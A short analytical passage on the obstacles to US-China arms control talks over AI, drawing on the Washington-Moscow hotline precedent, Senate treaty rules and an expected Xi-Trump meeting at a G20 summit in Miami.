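Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must first be open to making an agreement, and that they don't seem to be at present. Scholars of arms control usually concentrate on how to verify one. The article is about arms control in general, but its argument fits the AI talks well. Better sensors and sealed chips for verification would be of little use if both governments wanted to keep racing. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that summits are unlikely to substantially change relations between China and the United States, and that the United States has chosen strategic competition.

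American politics adds another difficulty. A formal treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate. Trump could make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but he has two years left in office, and a later president could drop it just as easily. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether the United States would still keep the agreement in 2029.

The history of the hotline between Washington and Moscow gives some reason for hope. They set it up in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agreed to ban most nuclear tests a few weeks later. Few people in 1962 would have guessed that an agreement was so close. But the two countries took another nine years to limit their missiles, and had to wait for better satellites first. If Washington and Beijing took as long to get from their AI channel to real limits, they would reach those limits in 2035.

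Trump says that Xi will come to the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026), which would give them another chance to talk. AsiaOne reports that they will probably have to settle their tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there.
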